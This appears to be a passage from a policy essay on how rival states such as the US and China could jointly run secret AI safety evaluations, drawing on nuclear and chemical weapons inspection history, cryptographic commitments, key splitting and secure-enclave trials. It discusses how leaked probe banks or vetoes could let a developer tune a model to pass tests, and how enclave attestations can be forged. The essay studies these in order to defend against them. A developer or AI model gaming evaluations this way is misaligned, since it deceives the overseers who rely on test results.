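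The organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April dealt with each of these failures. The UN would pay the staff, who would be subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Experts on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments. The flow would be "one-way only", though the staff could ask a government to clarify what it had sent.

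The new rules did not win over the states that had objected. Iraq rejected the commission, and three of the Council's five permanent members had abstained in the vote, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States had pressed hardest for inspections, but it and Britain invaded in March 2003 without waiting for UNMOVIC to finish. The American search teams that followed found no stockpiles either, which supported the result UNMOVIC had reached under its better staffing rules.

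### Iran's right to turn inspectors away

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its 1974 agreement with Iran lets Iran object to any inspector, when the agency proposes the person or at any time afterwards. Iran does not have to give a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its 35-member Board of Governors.

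On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of its most experienced inspectors there, who had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He condemned the step as unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, reported a Vienna diplomat's claim that Iran had excluded all the French and German members of the team, which already had no American or British ones.

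Iran described the step as retaliation for "political abuses" by those four governments, according to an AFP report that Persian Heritage reposted. The removals are equally consistent with that explanation and with a wish to get rid of the people who knew most about centrifuges. Because the rule doesn't require a reason, nobody outside the Iranian government can tell which it was.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits refusals more tightly. A state can refuse an inspector within 30 days of receiving the list. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the inspectorate has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team.

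### Evidence from other governments' intelligence services

Iran's longer dispute with the IAEA is over the source of the accusations against it. In 2005 the United States gave the agency files, said to come from a stolen Iranian laptop, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. In 2008 the agency acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran could therefore fairly complain that it had to answer documents it could not examine, whether or not they were genuine.

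After years of comparing the files with other information, the agency concluded in its final assessment in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. In 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel publicly named a warehouse that it said had held nuclear equipment. The agency's inspectors took samples there and found traces of uranium. Iran has suggested sabotage, but it can no longer dismiss the case as based only on Israeli documents, because the agency took the samples itself.

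On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of having in effect paved the way for the attack with its critical report of 31 May, according to The New Arab's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*. Iran has produced no proof that the agency knew of Israel's plans, but the order of events made the charge easy to believe. The agency had also accused Iran, reporting in May that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents.

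Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. It agreed on new procedures with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September, but cancelled them on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had made at least one visit since the attacks to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but had not visited any of the bombed ones. A new war began on 28 February.

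On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three (China, Russia and Niger) with eight abstentions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agency's statute obliges the Board to report a safeguards breach, but the Board had delayed doing so since June 2025 to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board was therefore open to accusations of acting politically, from Iran's allies over the referral and from Iran's critics over the delay.

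Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that by November the only recent inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

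### Russia and the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the worldwide ban on those weapons. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, asked it to join the UN in a Joint Investigative Mechanism that would name whoever had used chemical weapons in Syria. The Council had to renew the mandate each year, so any permanent member could end the investigation by veto.

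Russia, Syria's main ally, vetoed a renewal of the investigation's mandate on 24 October 2017. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the release of sarin, a nerve agent, that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in November, and the investigation closed.

Russian diplomats objected that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples that other people had collected. These were real weaknesses. The investigators had judged the town too dangerous to visit, and they noted hospital records showing that some patients were admitted before the attack. But the sarin contained chemical traces that matched Syria's own stock of ingredients, which Syria had handed over for destruction in 2014. Russia's objections do not easily explain that match,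 and Russia made them look like an excuse by moving to close the investigation before the report came out.

Western governments then bypassed the veto. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Russia called this an illegal intrusion on the Security Council's powers. The team set up to do this later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. The majority vote allowed the work to continue, but it also made the OPCW look more like the instrument of one bloc.

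Russia was itself suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. It proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which the OPCW's Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Days later the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of their car. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then cited confidential laboratory findings to claim that the samples contained another country's chemical. The OPCW explained that the substance came from a control sample it had sent to check that the laboratory was working properly.

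The most damaging material came from inside the OPCW. In 2019 an engineering assessment leaked in which a former inspector doubted that gas cylinders found in the Syrian town of Douma had fallen from the air. The official report found reasonable grounds to believe that an attacker had used chlorine there, but did not mention his view. Outside investigators concluded in February 2020 that he and a colleague had breached confidentiality and that their evidence was weak. They were probably right about the evidence. But if the official report had included a paragraph on the dissent and the reasons for rejecting it, Russia would have had much less to use against the OPCW.

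### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both enriched uranium in secret under military rule, and neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro to verify this. ABACC's inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. Most work for their own country's nuclear authorities and serve ABACC when it calls on them. Each country holds two of the four seats on the commission that runs the agency. The IAEA also inspects, under a separate agreement among the two states and the two agencies.

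These inspectors would not meet UNMOVIC's standards because of who employs them. The arrangement works because nobody pretends that they are neutral. A Brazilian inspector in Argentina is there to look after Brazil's interests, and Argentina has inspectors doing the same for it in Brazil. If one government turned inspectors away, the other could do the same within days.

ABACC also had an unusually good start. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant in 1983 before telling the public, and Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987. The two presidents toured each other's secret plants. The civilian governments that signed the 1991 agreement had therefore already seen most of what the inspectors would see. They also both wanted to satisfy foreign suppliers of nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so each had something to lose if the other dropped out. (Argentina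 joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.)

ABACC has also let Brazil keep its centrifuges secret. At the Resende enrichment plant, panels hid them while inspectors measured the uranium going in and coming out. The IAEA objected in 2004 and settled for a somewhat better view. ABACC has kept working through financial crises and bad relations between presidents, most recently Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei. But it has never had to accuse Brazil or Argentina of cheating, so nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive a finding that one side rejected.

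China and the United States could copy the reciprocity, since both have frontier models to test, but they have not yet done anything like the presidential visits. As an easier equivalent, each could let the other's testers watch a full safety test of a retired model, using probes that both sides then discard.

### Rules for an office that holds probes

UNMOVIC took its staff off their governments' payrolls, and ABACC uses openly national inspectors in matched roles. Either approach can work, but UNSCOM got into trouble by using UN inspectors who were still paid by their own governments. A joint probe office could hire its own director and engineers and let each rival post the same number of declared observers, who could watch everything but never handle probes alone. The observers would matter even if every employee had signed the required oath, because someone on a UN salary can still secretly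 work for an intelligence service.

The office also needs rules about what governments may give it, because the relays in Iraq show that equipment can be as dangerous as people. In an AI test, spying code would probably be hidden in the program that feeds probes to the model and records the answers, where a few extra lines could copy every transcript to the wrong government. Engineers from both rivals should be able to read that program and build it themselves before anyone uses it.

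Probes from an intelligence service raise the same problem as the laptop files. A government might offer an excellent probe on condition that the tested state never sees it, even after failing it. The office should not count such a probe towards the score. It could still use the probe as a tip and have its own authors write new ones on the same subject, much as the IAEA took its own samples at the warehouse that Israel had named. Donors should not get results for their own probes before the tested state does.

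A tested state needs some right to refuse testers, and Iran's case shows how to limit it. Suppose the office has 24 testers, six of whom are specialists in cyberattacks, and the tested state refuses eight, a third of the list. If it chose them at random, the chance that all six specialists would be among them is

C(18, 2) / C(24, 8) = 153 / 735,471,

or about 1 in 4,800. Such a refusal would be strong evidence that the state was aiming at expertise, unless the specialists all came from one or two countries and it was refusing nationalities. The office should therefore spread each skill across several nationalities. It could also allow each state one unexplained refusal per specialism, and none once it has announced a test.

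Just as Brazil hid its centrifuges, the tested state may reasonably hide things the test doesn't need, such as a model's weights and training methods. But the state should not be able to choose the date of the test or cancel the office's mandate while a result is pending. A fixed term of, say, five years, with no right to leave between the announcement of a test and its result, would have kept Russia's October 2017 veto from having the effect it did.

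To look for signs that trust is failing, the office can record how many days each state takes to grant access, how many testers each state refuses and in which specialisms, and whether a state's objections are moving from particular probes to the office's right to exist. Iraq banned monitoring less than three months after it banned inspections. If the office published these figures every quarter, both governments would see trust declining while they could still negotiate.

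### Where the comparison with nuclear and chemical inspection breaks down

The inspectors in all of these cases were looking for things with an agreed physical identity. Iran's agreement requires the IAEA to state its technical conclusion as an amount of material unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as the threshold at which it cannot rule out a weapon, so the stock would be enough for about ten. Iran and the United States agree on what a kilogram of uranium-235 is. Sarin likewise has one chemical formula, which laboratories in different countries can identify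 independently.

Iran and Russia still argued despite the agreed signatures, but about other questions, such as who had left the uranium or who had carried the samples. With an AI model, the two states can disagree about whether there is anything to explain. Suppose a model is tested on 400 dangerous requests, with the 25% limit used earlier. American graders count any answer that contains a usable step as assistance, and find 120 cases, or 30%. Chinese graders count only answers that would get someone all the way through the task, and find 88, or 22%. Both have graded the same transcripts honestly. Each figure has a chance error of about 2 percentage points, which running 10,000 probes would cut to less than half a point. The 8-point gap would remain because the graders define "assist" differently.

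Some researchers on AI treaties are more hopeful about borrowing from arms control, but mostly for things that states can count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with substantial preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than the checks that nuclear states managed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres within a few years of serious effort. These methods could show that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but they could not settle whether a reply was dangerous.

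AI testers have one advantage over weapons inspectors, which is that a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again months later. Sarin breaks down, and nobody can inspect an Iranian tunnel as it was before the bombing. To use this advantage, the two states would have to agree beforehand on how to grade the model's answers. Graders from both could mark a few hundred sample answers separately, argue over the ones they marked differently, and keep the agreed set as the standard for later tests.

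## Locking the probes so that no single party can open or change them

Cryptography can take away some of a custodian's power to leak, swap or select the probes, and can make any misuse of the remaining power obvious afterwards. Most of the methods are decades old and cost almost nothing to run. The exception is the *secure enclave*, a protected area of a chip that runs agreed code on data that the machine's owner cannot read. Companies have begun to test AI models this way, but the chips come mostly from American firms.

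### Fingerprinting the bank

A custodian can publish a short code computed from the bank now and use it later to prove that nobody has changed the bank. The custodian computes this code, called a *commitment*, with a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. The American standard, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

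The custodian puts the probes, answer keys and scoring program into one file, picks a long random number *r*, and publishes

c = H(*r* followed by the file),

where H is the hash function. When the time comes to open the bank, the custodian reveals *r* and the file, and anyone who receives them can recompute *c*. The random number stops a developer from using the published code to authenticate stolen goods. Without it, a developer that had bought an alleged copy of the bank could hash the copy and see at once whether it was genuine.

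In this simple version, checking one disputed probe means opening the whole file. The custodian can avoid that by hashing each probe separately with its own random number, then hashing the results in pairs and repeating until one string remains. To show that a particular probe belonged to a bank of 600, the custodian reveals only that probe, its random number and ten hashes, and the other 599 probes stay secret.

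Publishing a fingerprint of PortBench before DeepSeek released V4 Pro would have let a neutral examiner check CAISI's claim that it had fixed the test in advance. The rivals do not need to trust the same hash function, because the custodian can publish one fingerprint made with China's own standard, SM3, and another made with a function the other side trusts.

The commitment doesn't show that the probes are any good, that nobody has read them, or that the custodian made only one commitment. A dishonest custodian could publish the fingerprints of twenty different banks and later open whichever suited it, so the two governments should register a single commitment for each test. The testers could also ignore the committed bank unless the program that runs the test checks the fingerprint before it starts.

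The same method works on the model. A developer might submit a tame version for testing and sell a different one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, suggest hashing the weights and code at the test and again in the data centre that serves customers. They judged this close to ready, at one to four years away. The developer would also have to let someone check the machines in that data centre.

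### Splitting the key

A commitment stops anyone from changing the bank unnoticed, but a thief could still read it. The custodian therefore encrypts the bank and divides the key among several holders. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. To make five shares of which any three recover the key *k*, pick two random numbers *a* and *b* and compute

p(x) = k + ax + bx²

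for x = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. Each holder gets one value. With *k* = 11, *a* = 4, *b* = 7 and the prime 17, the shares are 5, 13, 1, 3 and 2. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so the first three holders can work out that *k* = 3 × 5 − 3 × 13 + 1 = −23, which leaves 11 when they count in seventeens. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is exactly one curve that fits their two shares. (Real keys are about 77 digits long.)

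Governments and companies already accept arrangements like this. In 2010 ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, divided the means of restoring the master key that protects the address system among seven people from seven countries, including the United States and China. Any five of them can restore the key if ICANN's own copies fail.

Suppose Washington and Beijing each hold one share of the key to a probe bank, and three neutral holders have one each. If any three shares open the bank, the Americans and two neutrals can open it without the Chinese, and the three neutrals can open it without either rival. Seven of the ten possible groups of three leave out at least one rival. To estimate the risk, assume that each neutral holder has a 5% chance each year of secretly giving its share to one of the rivals.

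| Rule for opening the bank | Who can open it without China's share? | Yearly chance that Washington gets in secretly | Can China block a test alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five shares | The US and two neutrals, or all three neutrals | 0.7% | No |
| Any four of five shares | The US and all three neutrals | about 0.01% | No |
| Both rivals' shares and one neutral's | Nobody | None | Yes |

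The calculation treats the neutral holders as independent. A spy service that can corrupt one of them has probably learned something about corrupting the others, so the true figures would be higher.

The last rule gives the best protection but the worst incentive, since a state that expects to fail can withhold its share, much as Russia used its veto on the investigators in Syria. Requiring any four shares looks like the best compromise. Neither rival can stop a test alone, and neither can open the bank without the other unless all three neutrals help. But if one rival refuses and a neutral holder has lost its share, nobody can open the bank, so each holder needs a well-guarded backup. The agreement should also treat withholding a share after a test is announced as a refusal to be tested.

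Splitting the key protects the bank only in storage. Some machine has to combine the shares, and whoever controls that machine can read every probe. Whoever creates the key also knows it, but the five holders can avoid this by generating it jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place before the test.

### Drawing the test at random

A tester who chooses which probes to use can pick the ones that a particular model will fail. The two states can prevent this with a procedure that the American computer scientist Manuel Blum described in 1981 as flipping a coin by telephone.

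Suppose the custodian has numbered the 600 probes and published a commitment to the numbered list. Each state picks a number at random and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are published, each state reveals its number, say 412 for the Americans and 377 for the Chinese. The sum is 789, and subtracting 600 gives 189, so the test uses that probe. If at least one state chose at random, every probe had the same chance of being used. Without the commitments, the second state to reveal its number would control the result. For example, if the Americans wanted probe 189 and had just heard "377", they could reply "412".

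For a real test, the two states would pick much longer numbers and feed the sum into a public program that selects, for example, 200 probes. The custodian has to commit to the numbered bank before the draw, because it could otherwise renumber the probes after seeing the result. The draw should come just before the test, or inside the machine that runs it, because a developer with a stolen copy of the bank could use an early draw to find out which probes to prepare for.

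The state that reveals its number second can still bias the draw, because it sees the result first and can claim a network failure and ask to start again. In the earlier example of 100 leaked probes in a bank of 600, a draw of 200 contains about 33 leaked probes on average. If the developer's government could abort nine draws and keep the best of ten, it would get about 40, and the measured rate would fall from 25% to 24%. That gain is small for nine suspicious breakdowns, but it could change a borderline result. To remove this weakness, each state can give the key holders a sealed copy of its number, which they open if that state goes silent.

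### Running a test that neither side can see

At some point one computer has to hold both the probes and the model, and whoever owns that computer can normally copy what the other side brought. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other wants to keep private. They argue that current practice mainly protects the developer, because testers who use its online service must rely on the developer's assurance that it isn't recording their prompts.

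An enclave can solve this problem. The chip maker builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. The maker also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature is genuine. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an *attestation*. Anyone can compare it remotely with the hashes of the software that both parties agreed to. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.

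Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a developer and a tester can use an enclave when each has something to hide:

1. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks the hashes. The request includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
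3. The developer uploads the model and the program that runs it. The tester uploads its prompts and its own program. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can first send a dummy version for the other to practise on.
4. Each reads the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
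5. Both approve the code. Nothing runs until they do.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two have agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

The power to switch off the enclave matters more between rivals than between business partners. A tested state that hosted the enclave could end any run it feared, so the custodian should be the one to start the machine.

### From five biology questions to a commercial model

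OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software called PySyft, tried the idea in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, using nothing secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public set of biology questions. Proposing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. The computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on the code took nearly all the rest. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the tester could see the model's design and Anthropic could read the testing code.

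The next trial used real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the hidden reserve of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

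Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so the trial is evidence only about the procedure. They also report where practice fell short of the design. Rebuilding Google's program from public components was too much work, so AVERI agreed to some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

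These gaps matter because an enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model. AVERI could sensibly accept this because the company had a reputation to lose and the prompts were of modest value, but a Chinese ministry testing a Google model with its best cyberweapon probes could not.

In the general design only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but in the trial AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand. Between rival states, that would give the testing state the transcripts and the tested state nothing, the arrangement most open to the charge that the test is a pretext. A grading program inside the enclave could release just the score, which as a whole percentage carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to leak the weights or even one answer. But the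 two states would have to limit the number of runs, since a tester who sees the score on 200 probes and then on 199 of them can often infer how the model did on the missing one. They would also have to agree on what the grading program counts as assistance, and its mistakes would be hard to find without reading the answers.

Most of the published evidence comes from people with an interest in the technology. Half of the double-blind paper's 30 authors work for Google and eight more work for OpenMined, while the first author lists both employers. Google sells enclaves to its cloud customers, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) advertised the latest range in June. Beers and Toner recommend OpenMined's tools to policymakers, but OpenMined thanks their research centre at Georgetown University as an early supporter. The claim that enclaves slow the computation by less than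 5% comes from NVIDIA's engineers. These interests don't make the account of the trial unreliable, and the paper itself reports the shortcomings. But the trial showed that a procedure works among partners who want it to succeed, and a state would need to know that it holds against an attacker.

Scale is another difficulty. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them just to hold it, and the links between them would need protection too. The trial also used prompts, but the most important tests of cyber abilities are long tasks in which a model runs programs. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model tampered with its own test program, because the hash would no longer match. That seems doubtful, since the chip takes its hashes as the software loads. They also warn that an administrator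 who could log in after the attestation could change the code.

### Whose chip and whose building

Scher and Thiergart, who studied how the United States and China could check each other, considered secure testing nearly solved in theory for simple evaluations. But they doubted that existing hardware was good enough for use between states. They pointed out that NVIDIA had not designed its protections to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that its chips had not been through the years of hostile testing that would justify confidence. If the chips had flaws that could not be fixed, new hardware could take several years.

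Later work has supported this worry. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an academic prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, cites several published attacks on such chips. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD enclaves use to sign their attestations. An attacker with such a key can run any software under a forged attestation. The Google trial relied on the same Intel technology. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an ordinary hacker lacks but a state has in any data centre on its own territory.

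Guards can deal with that problem, but not with a chip its maker has tampered with. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, and since 2022 Chinese laboratories have needed an American licence to buy an H100. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied there were any. Whether or not Beijing believed its own accusation, it would find it hard to entrust secret probes to an American chip a year or two later. American officials would object at least as strongly to a chip from Huawei.

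Running the test on one machine of each kind would make the score more trustworthy, because a state could not falsify the result on its own chips without producing a mismatch with the other machine. But both machines would hold the probes and the weights, so a back door in either would expose them. The rivals could accept that for an old model and probes they intend to discard, but not for their best models and probes.

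Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe problems with relying on security features inside chips. Scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design would address this, but they list that task as unsolved. They also propose small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing purpose-built devices that would show each side only the result. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

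Until then, the joint office could buy twenty identical servers, let each rival choose five at random to take apart, and pick one of the remaining ten at random for the test. If a supplier had tampered with one server, there would be a one in two chance that the inspectors would take it apart and a one in twenty chance that it would be used in the test. But it is not clear that the inspectors, or anyone else, could recognise a back door among the H100's 80 billion transistors.

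### A sealed test can still be unfair

Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the enclave would apply a wrong answer key just as it would a right one, and the commitment would prove only that the key had been wrong from the start. Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. If CAISI had run its test of Chinese political narratives in an enclave, DeepSeek would have received a bad score without learning that politics was on the test.

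Bucknall and colleagues see a compelling argument for testers working in the open, so that others can check the quality of their tests. They reply that an accreditation body could vet the testers, and that testers could keep sensitive probes secret while publishing more about the rest. Accreditation would only shift the quarrel between rivals to who runs the accrediting body. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything, which the joint office could be, but they expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

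The enclave could soften the problem by encrypting a complete record of the probes and the model's answers instead of erasing everything at the end. It could split the key among the same five holders and publish the record's fingerprint. If the enclave encrypted each item under a separate key, the holders could open an item that the tested state disputed and leave the others sealed. To help the state decide which items to dispute, the enclave could give it the number and broad subject of each probe its model had failed, but with only that information the state would mostly be guessing.

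## Writing probes with authors from rival states

Experts from both sides on the authoring panel have to catch errors in the answer key before anyone seals the question bank, because encryption cannot correct them. A US-Chinese panel of this kind exists only as a design. The nearest precedents are a mathematics contest for teenagers, three joint tests by friendly governments, and an exchange of tests between two American companies.

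### Agreeing on what counts as failure

Before anyone drafts a probe, the panel should specify in writing the behaviour it wants to test and what counts as a failing answer, because once drafts exist, each side can work out which definition favours its own models.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 requests to break into a computer network. The model refuses 60, attempts 40 and succeeds in 10. Its failure rate on the test is 40% if attempts count as failures and 10% if only successful break-ins do. Neither figure shows what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, because it never tried the other 60. If the two governments want to know that, they have to agree to let the panel test a version without refusals.

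The Network of government testers faced these choices in its third joint exercise, in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model given a malicious task passed only if it refused to do any part of it. Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure. That rule is reasonable for an office assistant, but in a test between rivals it would penalise a model for being too careful. Graders still disagreed about borderline tasks, such as whether a model may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The organisers first told the models that helped with grading only what counted as a failure, and had to rewrite the instructions to define a pass too. Seah and colleagues advise settling ambiguous tasks before testing starts.

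Rivals would also need to agree on the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the limit on computing and the languages. To show developers the style of the test, the panel should attach perhaps thirty sample probes with agreed marks, publish them and never use them in a test. A government that wants to wreck the project can stall at this stage, but the other side loses little because nobody has shared a secret yet.

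### Seats and quotas

Each rival should have the same number of seats, so that neither can outvote the other. If only the rivals had seats, as Argentina and Brazil do on the commission that runs their nuclear agency, any probe that one side disliked would end in a tie. Members from third states can break ties, but both rivals will suspect them of taking sides, since many of the countries with strong AI testing offices are American allies. One remedy is to let each rival nominate half of the third-state members and reject a few of the other's nominees.

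If each member of a panel of six Americans, six Chinese and twelve people from third states writes 25 probes, each rival supplies 150 of the 600 and the third states supply 300. The panel should also divide the bank by subject, difficulty, type of task and language, and each group should write the same share of every division as it does of the whole bank. Otherwise the Americans might write most of the hard hacking tasks and the Chinese most of the chemistry. If a Chinese model then did badly on American probes, nobody could tell whether the authors or the subject had caused it.

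Under quotas, a group with no good specialist in some subject will fill its share with mediocre probes, so the panel should let groups bring in outside experts and send weak drafts back.

Translation also causes problems. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that literal translation was not enough in the Network's second exercise. Some prompts referred to Japanese media figures, and English names left in translated prompts mixed the languages, which made the safety test less effective. Authors on a rival panel could draft in their own language, with a member of another group checking the translation against the original.

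### Reviews, vetoes and the seal

Each draft should then go to two reviewers, one from each of the groups that did not write it. They should attempt the probe before they see the answer key, then check that the key is right and that the task is possible and fits the specification. Hiding the author's name would discourage reprisals, though in a panel of 24, people will often guess who wrote a draft.

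The panel also needs a rule for draft probes that someone opposes. If every member had to consent, and each of the 24 objected independently to one probe in twenty, only 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, of the probes would survive, and those would probably be the blandest. Majority voting would keep nearly all of them, but third-state members could outvote a rival with a sound objection. A sensible compromise is to give each rival a few vetoes that require no reasons, and to have the third-state members decide every other objection on stated grounds.

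How small depends on how much damage a veto can do. Recall the model that assists with 30% of dangerous requests under a limit of 25%. Out of 600 probes it would assist with 180. If its government's reviewers could veto 60 probes, a tenth of the bank, and picked only ones the model would fail, the rate would be

(180 − 60) / (600 − 60) = 22%,

and the model would pass. With 30 vetoes the rate would be 150/570, or 26%, and it would still fail. Real reviewers can't guess this well unless they have tried the drafts on the model, so the panel should keep all drafts on its own machines. It should replace each vetoed probe with another on the same subject and of the same difficulty.

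When the reviews are finished, the panel gives the bank to the custodian, who publishes its fingerprint and splits the key among several holders. The panel should seal the reviewers' comments and the record of votes in the same file, so that if a tested state later disputes a probe, the examiner can check whether someone had already pointed out the fault.

### A reviewed probe is a known probe

This procedure has a serious flaw: the Chinese members between them read the whole bank, because every probe has a reviewer from each of the other groups. If their government collects what they know and passes it to a developer, the developer can train its model to refuse all 600 probes, and the measured rate falls from 30% to zero. If the Chinese members review nothing, the American probes are again a secret test written by a rival. Picking honest experts doesn't solve this, because a security ministry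 can order them to reveal the probes.

A larger panel protects against one disloyal member. In the panel of 24, each Chinese member writes 25 probes and reviews 75. That is a sixth of the bank, exactly enough to bring the measured rate down to 25% if leaked. In a panel of 48 with the same balance, each member would read a twelfth, and it would take two leakers to have the same effect. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, the yearly risk of a leak large enough for the model to pass falls from about 6% (at least one of six members) to 0.6% (at least two of twelve). But those figures assume that members leak independently, and a government can instruct all twelve.

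### How the Mathematical Olympiad sets its paper

The International Mathematical Olympiad has the same difficulty every year, because the people who choose its questions are also in charge of the contestants. It began in 1959 as a contest among seven Eastern Bloc countries. The United States joined in 1974 and China in 1985. Each country sends a team leader, usually a mathematician, and up to six school pupils, who sit two papers of three problems each.

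Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations*, every country except the host may propose up to six new problems, which only its leader can submit. A committee appointed by the host reduces the proposals to a shortlist. The leaders then meet as a jury and choose the six contest problems from the shortlist by simple majority, with one vote per country. They also approve the marking schemes and every translation. A leader who sees that the team is already familiar with a shortlisted problem must tell the jury.

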